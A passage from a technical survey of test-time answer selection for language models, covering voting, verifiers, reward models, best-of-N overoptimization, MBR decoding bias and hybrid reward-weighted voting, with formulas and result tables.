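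When Chen matched the models for accuracy, one answer from each of three models beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average. A jury therefore works best when its models are about equally good. A developer who knows that one model is clearly stronger in a subject may do better using that model alone.

The benefit is also smaller for yes-or-no judgements. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that each judged whether a claim was true. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each accepts a false claim, both accept it with probability

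p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces them to 6.8%. Using one kind of hidden-state probe to read each model's judgement, Gorbett and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Shared errors were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another kind of probe they were slightly higher across families. When only two verdicts are possible, two models that are both wrong always agree, whereas in mathematics they can give different wrong numbers.

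A jury is less promising for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, whereas averaging three forecasts with independent errors would reduce it by 67%.

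Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they tend to agree more if they are more accurate. Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than their overall preferences for each option would explain, but the evidence was clear only for the smaller models.

### Voting and verification at equal compute

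A generative verifier can use much more compute than an ordinary reward model because it writes a critique of each response before judging it. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared such verifiers with voting at the same total compute. The generator, or a fine-tuned copy of it, checked each solution several times, and the solution with the highest average score became the final answer.

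If the model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, the total cost, measured in solutions, is

C = S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Voting has V = 0, so its cost is S. With 32 checks per solution, each twice as long as the solution, every candidate costs as much as 65 plain samples.

With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the verifier at this setting matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions but used about 16 times as much compute. Using fewer checks per solution reduced this to eight times. Counting only solutions would make the verifier look four times as efficient as the vote.

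The table compares each verifier with the best accuracy achieved by voting. The verifiers in the first three rows are fine-tuned copies of the original models, and those in the other rows are the original models themselves.

| Generator and test | Compute needed to match the vote | Compute needed for a further gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
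| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Accuracy nearly doubled |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

Voting was better at low budgets in every case. On MATH, it levelled off at about 128 solutions, after which only verification could still improve. The gains were largest on hard problems, reaching a relative 30% on the hardest level of MATH.

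Some of the gains are too small to rely on. Singhi and colleagues used 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions, so a gain of 2.5% on GPQA is at most two questions.

They also estimated how to divide a budget C between solving and checking. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split would therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

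These results don't apply to a reward model that reads each response once and outputs a score. Such a model may add little to the total computation, so its accuracy matters more.

### Voting against process reward models as the pool grows

Process reward models have often failed to beat voting. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), two versions of a new reward model did worse than a vote when used alone. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, found the same problem with stronger generators. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model often did worse than a vote when they used it to choose among 8 to 64 responses from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on three mathematics contests.

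The generators may have been better than the reward model at judging solutions. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5, QwQ-32B 83.7 and the reward model 78.3. A reward model that has trouble finding mistakes in these solutions is unlikely to correct a vote among responses from a stronger model.

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, give a case where a reward model clearly does better. They trained it to predict how much the beginning of a solution helps someone finish the problem. Small "student" models attempt each problem with and without that beginning, and the gain is

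gain = (success rate with the beginning) − (success rate without it)

If a student solves a problem 30% of the time alone and 55% of the time after reading the first few steps, the gain is 25 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues adjusted the gains for differences in the students' abilities, averaged them over several students, and turned them into 280,000 comparisons, which they used to train a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The model scores each finished response in full to select one.

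One study tested a reward model on three sets of mathematics problems, with four generators and pools of up to 128 responses. It was the best selector or close to it throughout, and its advantage was greatest in large pools, where voting often stopped improving. Reward models trained to judge individual steps did less well. Its training problems came from MATH, so the experiment tested the reward model only in a familiar subject.

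In Kang and colleagues' self-certainty experiments, a mathematics reward model beat the vote on GSM8K but narrowly lost to it on a less familiar task, predicting the output of Python programs. The ModeX and SCATR experiments also included process reward models, but did not include a plain vote for comparison.

### When each method should win

A simple calculation explains much of this disagreement. Suppose a generator answers correctly with probability p. A reward model gives a high score to a correct response with probability t and to a wrong one with probability f, and the selector picks at random among the high-scoring responses. If the pool is large enough to contain at least one, the selected response is correct with probability

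pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Equivalently, the reward model multiplies the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), by t/f. Voting instead depends on Δ, the correct answer's lead over the most common wrong answer.

The table compares a vote among 64 responses with three reward models. The remaining probability in each row is spread over many rare wrong answers.

| Probability of correct answer / strongest wrong answer | Vote | Strong reward model (t = 0.8, f = 0.05) | Moderate (t = 0.8, f = 0.2) | Weak (t = 0.6, f = 0.5) |
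|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% | 100% | 98% | 94% | 83% |
| 40% / 30% | 83% | 91% | 73% | 44% |
| 30% / 40% | 17% | 87% | 63% | 34% |
| 5% / 40% | 0% | 46% | 17% | 6% |

On easy questions, even a strong reward model can do worse than a vote, because it occasionally gives its highest score to a wrong response that the vote would have rejected. On questions where the most common answer is wrong, even the weak reward model does better than the vote.

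On a test with 95 questions like those in the first row and five like those in the third, voting scores 95.8%, the moderate reward model 92.6% and the strong one 97.9%. These scores resemble Liu's results on MATH-500, where voting already did well and most of the verifiers lowered accuracy. AIME 2024 had more questions on which the correct answer was in the minority, so a good verifier could raise accuracy much more. In a subject unfamiliar to the reward model, t and f move closer together and the model's choices become closer to random.

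A good reward model can work with far fewer samples than a vote needs. For the strong reward model in the third row, four samples give 65%. But a larger pool doesn't correct a reward model's consistent mistakes. If the model always fails to detect the error behind the most common wrong answer, f is almost as high as t for those responses, however many the generator produces.

The calculation also treats t/f as fixed, so it leaves out overoptimization, which can make accuracy fall in large pools.

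Scoring responses takes compute, so a reward model has fewer candidates to choose from under a fixed budget. Let c be the compute needed to score a response divided by the compute needed to generate it. A budget that covers 64 unscored samples then covers 64/(1 + c) scored ones, which is 58 with a reward model a tenth of the generator's size and 32 with one of the same size. A generative verifier that makes four checks per response, each twice as long as the solution, leaves only seven candidates. With 32 such checks, the budget doesn't cover even one candidate.

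A developer can estimate Δ, t and f from a few hundred questions with known answers, if those questions resemble the ones users will ask. Without such questions, the developer can't tell whether a reward model's preference for a minority answer is a correction or a mistake.

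## Whether these selectors can be exploited as reward models are

The calculation in the previous section assumed that a reward model is equally accurate in small and large pools. In practice, its accuracy can fall as the pool grows, because best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response, which favors the responses that the reward model most overrates. Voting avoids this problem, but a selector that returns the response with the highest learned score can still have it, even if the score comes from the language model itself.

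### Why the top score misleads

Suppose a reward model's score is S = R + ε, where R is the true quality of a response and ε is an error that averages zero. The response with the highest score in a pool tends to have both high quality and a large positive error. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a response with score s is

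E[R | S = s] = E[R] + (s − E[R]) · Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(ε))

If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 64 responses scores 3.3 above average, with 1.65 of that coming from quality and the other half from error.

In this example, a larger pool still gives better responses, though quality improves less than the scores do. Quality falls only if the errors follow a different pattern near the top of the ranking. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a fault that makes the reward model score it above every response without the fault. The chance that best-of-N returns a faulty response is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is about 1% with ten samples, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the fault because it affects so few responses.

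Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this as a formula. Let u be the share of the model's responses that a given response outscores, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that rank. The expected quality of the response that best-of-N returns is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du

Every rank has equal weight with one sample, but with 64 samples the top 1% of ranks has 47% of the weight. Because weight shifts toward the top ranks as N grows, V(N) can fall only if Q(u) declines somewhere, and in large pools only the top ranks matter. The reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy at those ranks. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, a score had a ranking accuracy of 83%, yet selecting by it gave worse results in larger pools.

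They also worked out what happens in very large pools for several kinds of error, assuming that quality has an upper and a lower limit:

| Distribution of the errors | Quality of the selected response |
|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches the best possible |
| Laplace (large errors are more common) | Levels off above the average response |
| Heavy-tailed (very large errors are more common still) | Returns to that of a random response |
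| Normal, but most variable for bad responses | Can fall below that of a random response |

When errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from high quality, so it is almost no evidence that the response is good.

### The divergence bound

Researchers often plot quality against how far selection has moved the output away from the model's ordinary responses. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If no two responses tie, best-of-N returns a response at rank u N · uᴺ⁻¹ times as often as the model writes it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the returned responses, which works out to

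log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 0.64 for four samples, 3.2 for 64 and 10.0 for 60,000, so each further step requires a much larger pool.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two possible responses, each with a probability of 50%, and the reward model prefers one of them. As N grows, best-of-N soon returns the preferred response almost every time. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, but the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is close to exact when every individual response is very improbable, as long texts usually are.

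The same bound applies to any selector that returns one of N independent samples, because no rule can return a type of response more often than the pool contains it. But the divergence measures only how far the output has moved, so it would be the same for a selector that always picked the worst response as for one that always picked the best.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Human ratings are too expensive for measuring quality over thousands of pool sizes and reward models, so Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They used each smaller model for best-of-N and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

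The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, it closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial gain and β the later loss. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, it reaches 0.83 with about 43 samples, then drops to 0.66 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000.

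Larger reward models had a smaller β, so selection harmed quality less. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger model to write the responses barely changed where quality peaked.

Normal errors like those in the first example can't cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favouring length beyond the point where it helps. The experiment can't show how human judges would rate the responses, because the gold model has its own errors.

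### Newer reward models

Aouad and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. In their theoretical model, the improvement over a random response is at most

σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons used for training, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, selecting harder can't raise this limit. The amount of selection that a reward model can support therefore grows only slowly with its training data.

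Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline on questions with known answers. They drew up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B and chose among them with an older reward model, OASST. They also trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses. Its predictions are less accurate for unusual responses, so the response with the lowest prediction error should be fairly typical. The last column shows the results of returning that response and ignoring the reward score.

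| Test | Reward model, best pool size | Reward model, 512 samples | Lowest prediction error, 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% |

The last column supports the idea that unusual responses cause the decline. GSM8K gives the best evidence, because the scores on the other two tests are suspiciously low. Ahmed and Elafifi, for example, measured 23% for a single response from the same language model on a sample of MATH-500, so problems with formatting or extracting answers may explain part of the result.

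Overoptimization is less common in small pools. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of the responses was at least as accurate as the pool as a whole. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a test of short Python programs. Selecting with Eurus-RM-7B worked best with two samples, and accuracy was 5.9 points lower with 32. For three other reward models, accuracy fell as soon as there was a second sample, and by 32 samples it had fallen 17.1 points for InternLM2-7B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B. Even a very large reward model can therefore fail this way.

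The 59 successful combinations could still fail in larger pools. A fault that affects only the top 0.1% of ranks can change accuracy by up to about three points with 32 samples and up to 63 points with 1,000.

Overoptimization also affects models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that choosing from a larger pool makes it more likely that the selected action has a score that is too high. Choosing at random, weighted towards higher scores, helped only modestly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an algorithm that finds the best amount of selection but needs a sample of true quality ratings.

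### Why voting is different

Voting also takes a maximum, but over the vote counts of different answers, and a larger pool makes each answer's share of the vote more accurate. If the model gives an answer 40% of the time, that share typically varies by about 15 percentage points with ten samples and by 5 with 100. A reward model scores each response separately, so its errors don't average out, and one large overestimate is enough to get a bad response selected.

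In the example with one faulty response in 1,000, the faulty responses would get about 0.1% of the votes in a pool of any size. Even if they all gave the same answer, they would almost never win a large vote.

If the model's most probable answer has probability p, the divergence approaches log(1/p) as the vote settles on that answer. For p = 0.4 this limit is 0.92, slightly less than the bound for best-of-6, and the divergence stays near it however many more samples the developer draws. Voting can still lose accuracy as the pool grows, because the most common answer to some questions is wrong. The loss ends once every vote has settled, and it comes from common errors rather than rare responses that are overrated.

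### Metric bias in MBR decoding

MBR decoding averages over references and then takes a maximum over candidates. Suppose the utility function gives candidate y and reference r the score

u(y, r) = true similarity + b(y) + e(y, r)

where b(y) is an error that the function makes about y whatever the reference, and e(y, r) is an error that varies between references. Averaging over more references removes the second error but leaves the first. Adding candidates creates more chances to find one with a large b(y), just as in best-of-N.

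Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that choosing translations with COMET can lead to wrong numbers and names. They sampled 100 translations per sentence between German and English and chose among them with several utility functions. In one German sentence, a musician called Green had left a band in 1970, but the translation chosen with COMET gave the year as 1980. Another chosen translation misspelled the name of Algeria's president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". They saw such errors even when most of the samples had the right number or name.

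The table gives the share of numbers that were wrong, after a manual check, in both translation directions. It also gives an F1 score for how well people's names matched a human translation into German.

| Utility function | Wrong numbers | Matching names |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% | 62.5% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% | 62.4% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% | 54.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% | 53.3% |

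Beam search scored 70.0% on names. A second human translation scored only 77.7%, so the automatic check must have missed many correct names. COMET may be insensitive to errors in names and numbers because one wrong letter or digit hardly changes its representation of a sentence. Retraining the 2020 version on artificial examples of such errors raised its score on names to 60.5%, still below the word-overlap measures.

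Another trained metric won't necessarily detect the problem. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 translations per passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro in 14 language directions. On every metric that compares a translation with a reference, the translations selected with that metric had the best average score. They also tended to score well on related metrics. Compared with greedy decoding (temperature zero), selecting with MetricX, a trained metric that estimates errors, improved the MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66, where lower is better. The score on XCOMET-XXL, another trained metric, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, but the score on chrF, an untrained metric, fell from 57.2 to 50.3.

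Kovacs and colleagues then had people mark errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language directions. Overall, MBR decoding with a single trained metric was no better than greedy decoding. They suggest it may favour fluent but inaccurate translations. Ranking the candidates separately with several metrics and choosing the one with the best average rank did significantly better than greedy decoding. With this method, a candidate that exploits an error in one metric also needs good ranks from the others to be chosen.

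This result differs from that of Freitag and colleagues, whose translators preferred translations chosen with BLEURT to those from beam search. The two experiments used different metrics and language models. Gemini's ordinary translations may already have had few errors for a trained metric to correct.

Larger pools don't always make metric bias worse. Soetedjo and colleagues argue that they do, but their experiment kept 256 candidates and increased only the number of references, from 4 to 256. Adding references improved almost every score, including scores from metrics not used for selection. With chrF as the selection metric, for example, the COMET score rose from 73.6 to 75.7. The result fits the formula above, since more references reduce random error. Testing whether larger pools increase exploitation would require adding candidates.

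Untrained similarity measures are less likely than reward models to favour a rare, overrated response. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, drew 128 chat responses per prompt and reduced their embeddings to ten dimensions. A response's average similarity to the pool correlated at −0.85 with its distance from the centre, so responses far from the others are rarely chosen. They used this property to restrain a reward model. The drawback is that these measures favour typical responses, and averaging can't correct a model whose typical response is wrong. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, therefore combined samples from several versions of a model, which helped more when the versions gave more varied output.

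### Confidence scores

Selecting by token probabilities replaces a reward model's errors with different ones. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3 and then repeats one phrase for 800 tokens at −0.01. The overall average is −0.07, so the response ranks above an ordinary finished one at −0.3. If one response in 200 contains such a loop, the chance that a pool includes at least one is 4% with eight responses and 27% with 64.

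Selection by perplexity showed this preference in Kang and colleagues' experiments. It also lost a little accuracy on MATH in larger pools, which resembles the decline with reward models. Endless loops can't explain this loss, because Kang and colleagues had already removed responses without an answer.

Self-certainty showed no such decline, but a pool of 64 is too small to provide much evidence about faults that occur once in 1,000 responses. Selecting from larger pools could still exploit self-certainty's preference for digits and symbols. DeepConf reduces the risk by letting the most confident 10% of responses vote, so one response with an extreme score can't decide the result unless the vote is very close.

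### Self-grades and probes

Gui and colleagues' formula applies to any score, including a model's grades for its own responses and the output of a hidden-state probe. Returning the response with the highest grade therefore creates the same risk of exploitation as best-of-N with a reward model. Repeated grading doesn't remove this risk, because the model's consistent errors remain.

When a model grades its own responses, selection may also run into the grader's blind spots with fewer samples, because the model may overlook its own most common mistakes, which even a small pool contains. A separate reward model may overrate a kind of response that the language model rarely writes, in which case the problem appears only in a large pool.

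Direct evidence is limited and mixed. As pools grew larger, accuracy rose with Zhao and colleagues' self-verification on hard questions but fell with SCATR's probes on some mathematics tasks. The pools in both experiments were small enough that rare faults could have gone unnoticed.

Selecting the response with the most extreme learned score isn't always harmful. Yu and colleagues selected the response with the lowest prediction error from up to 512 samples, and accuracy on GSM8K fell only one point from its peak. The responses with the lowest errors were typical ones, which tend to be correct when the model is usually right.

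### When the scores become training rewards

Selection leaves the language model unchanged, so a fault that appears in one response in 1,000 will be just as rare in the next pool. Training on the same score makes high-scoring responses more likely, so a fault that scores well can become more common with every round. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn higher rewards, produced far more divergence than best-of-N. They also found that the gold score rose and then fell during training.

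A developer can use votes as rewards without an answer key by sampling several responses to each question and rewarding those that match the most common answer. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, credit a method called TTRL (2025) with introducing this approach and note that such rewards have improved results in mathematics. They also cite *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), which analyses how the method fails when the majority answer is wrong.

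In the earlier example, a wrong answer has probability 0.4 and a correct one has probability 0.3. A vote over many samples picks the wrong answer, but the pool still contains correct responses that another selector could find. Training on the vote makes the wrong answer more likely until the correct one almost disappears, so even oracle selection fails. A model could also earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question, since its samples would then always agree.

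Certainty can also serve as a reward. Intuitor trains models to increase their self-certainty. *No Free Lunch* (2025) studies how far such training can go in mathematics. Jin and colleagues tested such training on code, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 6,753 programming problems, with 16 responses per problem. They trained four versions with different certainty scores as rewards: self-certainty, entropy, average log-probability, and the gap between the two most probable tokens. For a fifth, the reward came from running the programs on tests.

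The certainty rewards worked at first. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on entropy peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, and the one trained on average log-probability peaked at 15.1% after 50. Training on test results gave 15.4% after 100 steps. All the certainty-trained models then levelled off or declined, and the one trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

| | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Test results, step 100 |
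|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 7,300 | 731–1,049 | 5,300 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

The certainty-trained models had learned to write short, confident responses with little reasoning. When Kang and colleagues used some of these scores only for selection, the selected responses tended to be longer. The same score can therefore cause opposite biases in selection and training, because training can make common the kinds of response that were once too rare to appear in a pool.

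Training also made the score less useful for selection. After 105 steps on self-certainty, the model was more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, and the difference in confidence between them had shrunk. The range of solutions narrowed too. With the reward based on the gap between tokens, the share of AIME problems with a correct answer among 32 samples fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105, a loss that a better selector can't recover.

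Jin and colleagues then trained some of these models on test results for 40 more steps. The self-certainty model from step 50 reached 15.1% accuracy, about the same as training on test results from the beginning, but the one from step 105 reached only 12.0%. They conclude that the damage is hard to reverse, but the results for two of the other certainty rewards fit this less well. Models first trained on entropy and on the token gap recovered to 14.8% and 14.2% from step 105, close to the 15.1% and 14.6% they reached from step 50.

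The timing also depends on the training setup. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems, responses did not shorten sharply until around step 70. The number of samples per problem, the temperature and the model size also affected how soon the decline began. Jin and colleagues recommend using certainty rewards only early in training. They did not test vote rewards, because it's hard to tell whether two programs are equivalent.

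### Which biases remain

The table compares the methods when a developer uses them only for selection.

| Selector | Exploitable errors of a reward model | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Avoided | The model's most common answer, right or wrong |
| MBR decoding with word overlap or general embeddings | Mostly avoided | Typical responses, and any preference of the measure for certain lengths |
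| MBR decoding with a trained metric or judge | Inherited | Mistakes that the metric overlooks, such as wrong numbers |
| USC | Mostly avoided | Common answers, and errors in reading a long prompt |
| Token probabilities | Replaced | Predictable wording, and repetition with some scores |
| Self-grading | Replaced | Mistakes that the model makes both when answering and when grading |
| Hidden-state probes | Inherited on a smaller scale | Features that went with correct labels in the training data |

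A developer with labelled responses can use Gui and colleagues' test to check whether a score is safe at a given pool size. The developer ranks the responses to each question by score and checks whether the top eighth is less accurate than the whole pool. If it is, the developer uses a second calculation to find the best pool size and draws no more samples than that.

Gui and colleagues set these limits on half of their data and evaluated them on the other half. Compared with always using 32 samples, the limits raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points across all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points on the six that had failed the test. The reward models' overall ranking accuracy predicted which combinations needed a limit about as well as the test did, even though it is less directly related to the result of best-of-N.

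## Combining votes with reward scores

A hybrid selector uses both the quality of the reasoning, which voting doesn't measure, and how often the model gives each answer, which isn't part of best-of-N. High scores can move a rare correct answer above a common wrong one, and the votes limit the effect of a single overrated response.

### One pool, three answers

Take the pool of eight from the first section, and suppose a reward model scores the responses from 0 to 1:

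| Final answer | Reward scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.55 |
| 64 (correct) | 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 | 2.45 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Best-of-N returns 12, which has the highest single score but only one vote. Voting returns 50, which has four votes but low scores. Adding up the scores for each answer returns 64, the correct answer, which is a close second in both highest single score and number of votes.

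### Reward-weighted voting

Adding up the scores is called reward-weighted voting, or weighted best-of-N. If aᵢ is the final answer of response yᵢ, the method returns

â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ R(x, yᵢ) · 1[aᵢ = a]

The winning answer depends on where zero falls on the reward model's scale, which the usual training loss leaves arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score in the example gives answer 50 a total of 5.55 and answer 64 a total of 5.45, so 50 wins. Subtracting 1 instead makes every score negative, and answer 12 wins because it has the fewest negative scores to add up. Such shifts don't affect best-of-N.

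This may explain a failure that Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) report in *Majority of the Bests*. On a test of commonsense questions, with 128 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, a plain vote scored 75.8%. Reward-weighted voting scored 76.8% with the reward model ArmoRM but 36.4% with another, GRM.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, work out what the weights should be. They assume that the samples are independent, that each is correct with probability q, and that the m − 1 wrong answers are equally likely. For each candidate answer, they calculate how probable the whole pool and its scores would be if that answer were correct. After taking logarithms and dropping the terms that all candidates share, each response with score sᵢ gives its answer a vote of

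wᵢ = log[P(sᵢ | correct) / P(sᵢ | wrong)] + log[q(m − 1) / (1 − q)]

The first term measures the evidence from the score, and the second measures how reliable the generator is. Suppose 10% of correct responses and 40% of wrong ones get a certain score, with q = 0.4 and m = 5. The weight is −1.39 + 0.98 = −0.41, so each response with that score lowers its answer's total, whereas an ordinary sum of positive scores would raise it.

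Nobody knows these probabilities for a new question, so Kuang and colleagues also tried a simpler weight, logit(s) − logit(b), where logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s)). Scores below b count as negative votes, and the developer chooses b using questions with known answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH problems with 32 samples, averaged over five small generators. The last column uses weights estimated separately for each question from its correct answer, which is impossible in real use.

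| Process reward model | Best-of-32 | Plain vote | Reward-weighted vote | Calibrated vote | Weights from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 52.7% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 61.8% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Llama3.1-DeepSeek-8B | 58.9% | 57.1% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.3% | 59.2% | 63.5% | 65.9% | 68.4% |

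The calibrated vote beat best-of-32 and both other votes with all five reward models. Plain reward-weighted voting did worse than best-of-32 with two of them, apparently because it gave too much weight to frequent answers with low scores. An unweighted vote ignores the reward model, so its accuracy should be the same for all five. The figure for Skywork is different, which suggests that some of the responses were different.

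Calibration used 1,000 labelled questions. The gain was smaller outside mathematics, where the calibrated vote scored 58.8% across 11 subjects and the reward-weighted vote scored 57.7%. The theory also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, so it gives too much weight to repeated answers when many samples share a misconception.

### Optimal-policy MBR

Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues avoid the problem of the arbitrary zero by using exponential weights. They start from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which is to find the distribution over responses with the highest value of

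average reward − β · (divergence from the original model)

The solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(R/β). Instead of training a model to match this distribution, they apply the weights to the existing samples and run MBR decoding:

ŷ = arg max over yᵢ of Σⱼ wⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ), with wⱼ = exp(Rⱼ/β) / Σₖ exp(Rₖ/β)

When the utility is whether two answers match, this is a weighted vote. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. A very large β makes the weights nearly equal, as in ordinary voting, and a very small β puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring response, as in best-of-N. In the example pool, the vote returns 50 at β = 10, 64 at β = 0.2 and 12 at β = 0.05.

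Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues drew up to 256 samples from five models on MATH-500, and chose β on 500 other problems. A value of 0.1 suited most models, but one small generator with a much stronger reward model needed 0.001. Neither best-of-N nor reward-weighted voting was better for every model, but the method mostly matched or beat whichever was better. On programming problems, with word overlap as the utility, it came close to best-of-N, the strongest baseline.

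The weights can also determine when sampling stops. If the highest possible score is 1, a response with score R counts as exp((R − 1)/β) of a sample. At β = 0.1, a score of 0.9 counts as 0.37 and a score of 0.5 as less than 0.01, so questions whose responses score low get more samples. In one setting with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator, the system drew a single response for all but roughly the hardest 15% of MATH-500 problems. The rule worked badly for programming, because a reward model trained on mathematics gave almost every program a low score and the system kept sampling.

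### Majority-of-the-Bests

Rakhsha and colleagues start from the observation that best-of-N can give different answers when repeated with new samples. On one question, a small model was right 30% of the time, and best-of-N stayed below 80% however many samples it used. If the correct answer is still the most common result of best-of-N, a vote over repeated runs would find it almost every time. New runs are expensive, so Majority-of-the-Bests imitates them with the existing pool:

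1. Draw m responses from the pool at random, with replacement, where m is smaller than N.
2. Record the final answer of the response with the highest reward.
3. Repeat this many times and return the answer recorded most often.

The program can skip the random draws. If it ranks the responses from lowest score (k = 1) to highest (k = N), the response at rank k wins a draw with probability

(k/N)ᵐ − ((k − 1)/N)ᵐ

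It then adds up these probabilities for each answer. With m = 2 in the example pool, the answer 64 wins 52% of the draws, 50 wins 25% and 12 wins 23%. The method is a vote weighted by reward rank, much like Borda voting by confidence.

The value of m controls the balance between votes and reward scores. At m = 1, the method is an ordinary vote. If m equals N, the top-scoring response wins at least 63% of the draws, so the result always matches best-of-N. A value near √N worked well. With 128 samples and m = 11, the top-scoring response wins only 8% of the draws, so a single overrated response can't decide the result unless the vote is close. Rakhsha and colleagues also give a rule that picks m automatically by looking for a value where changing m barely alters the results. This rule worked about as well as using √N.

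They tested three small generators and two reward models on five sets of questions and reported improvements over best-of-N in 25 of the 30 setups. At 128 samples, their tables show 23 gains, two ties and five losses. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B with GRM.

| Selector | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro, mathematics | MMLU-Pro, chemistry | GSM8K | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-128 | 64.0% | 66.1% | 49.0% | 81.0% | 77.7% |
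| Plain vote | 66.4% | 65.6% | 52.5% | 80.4% | 76.2% |
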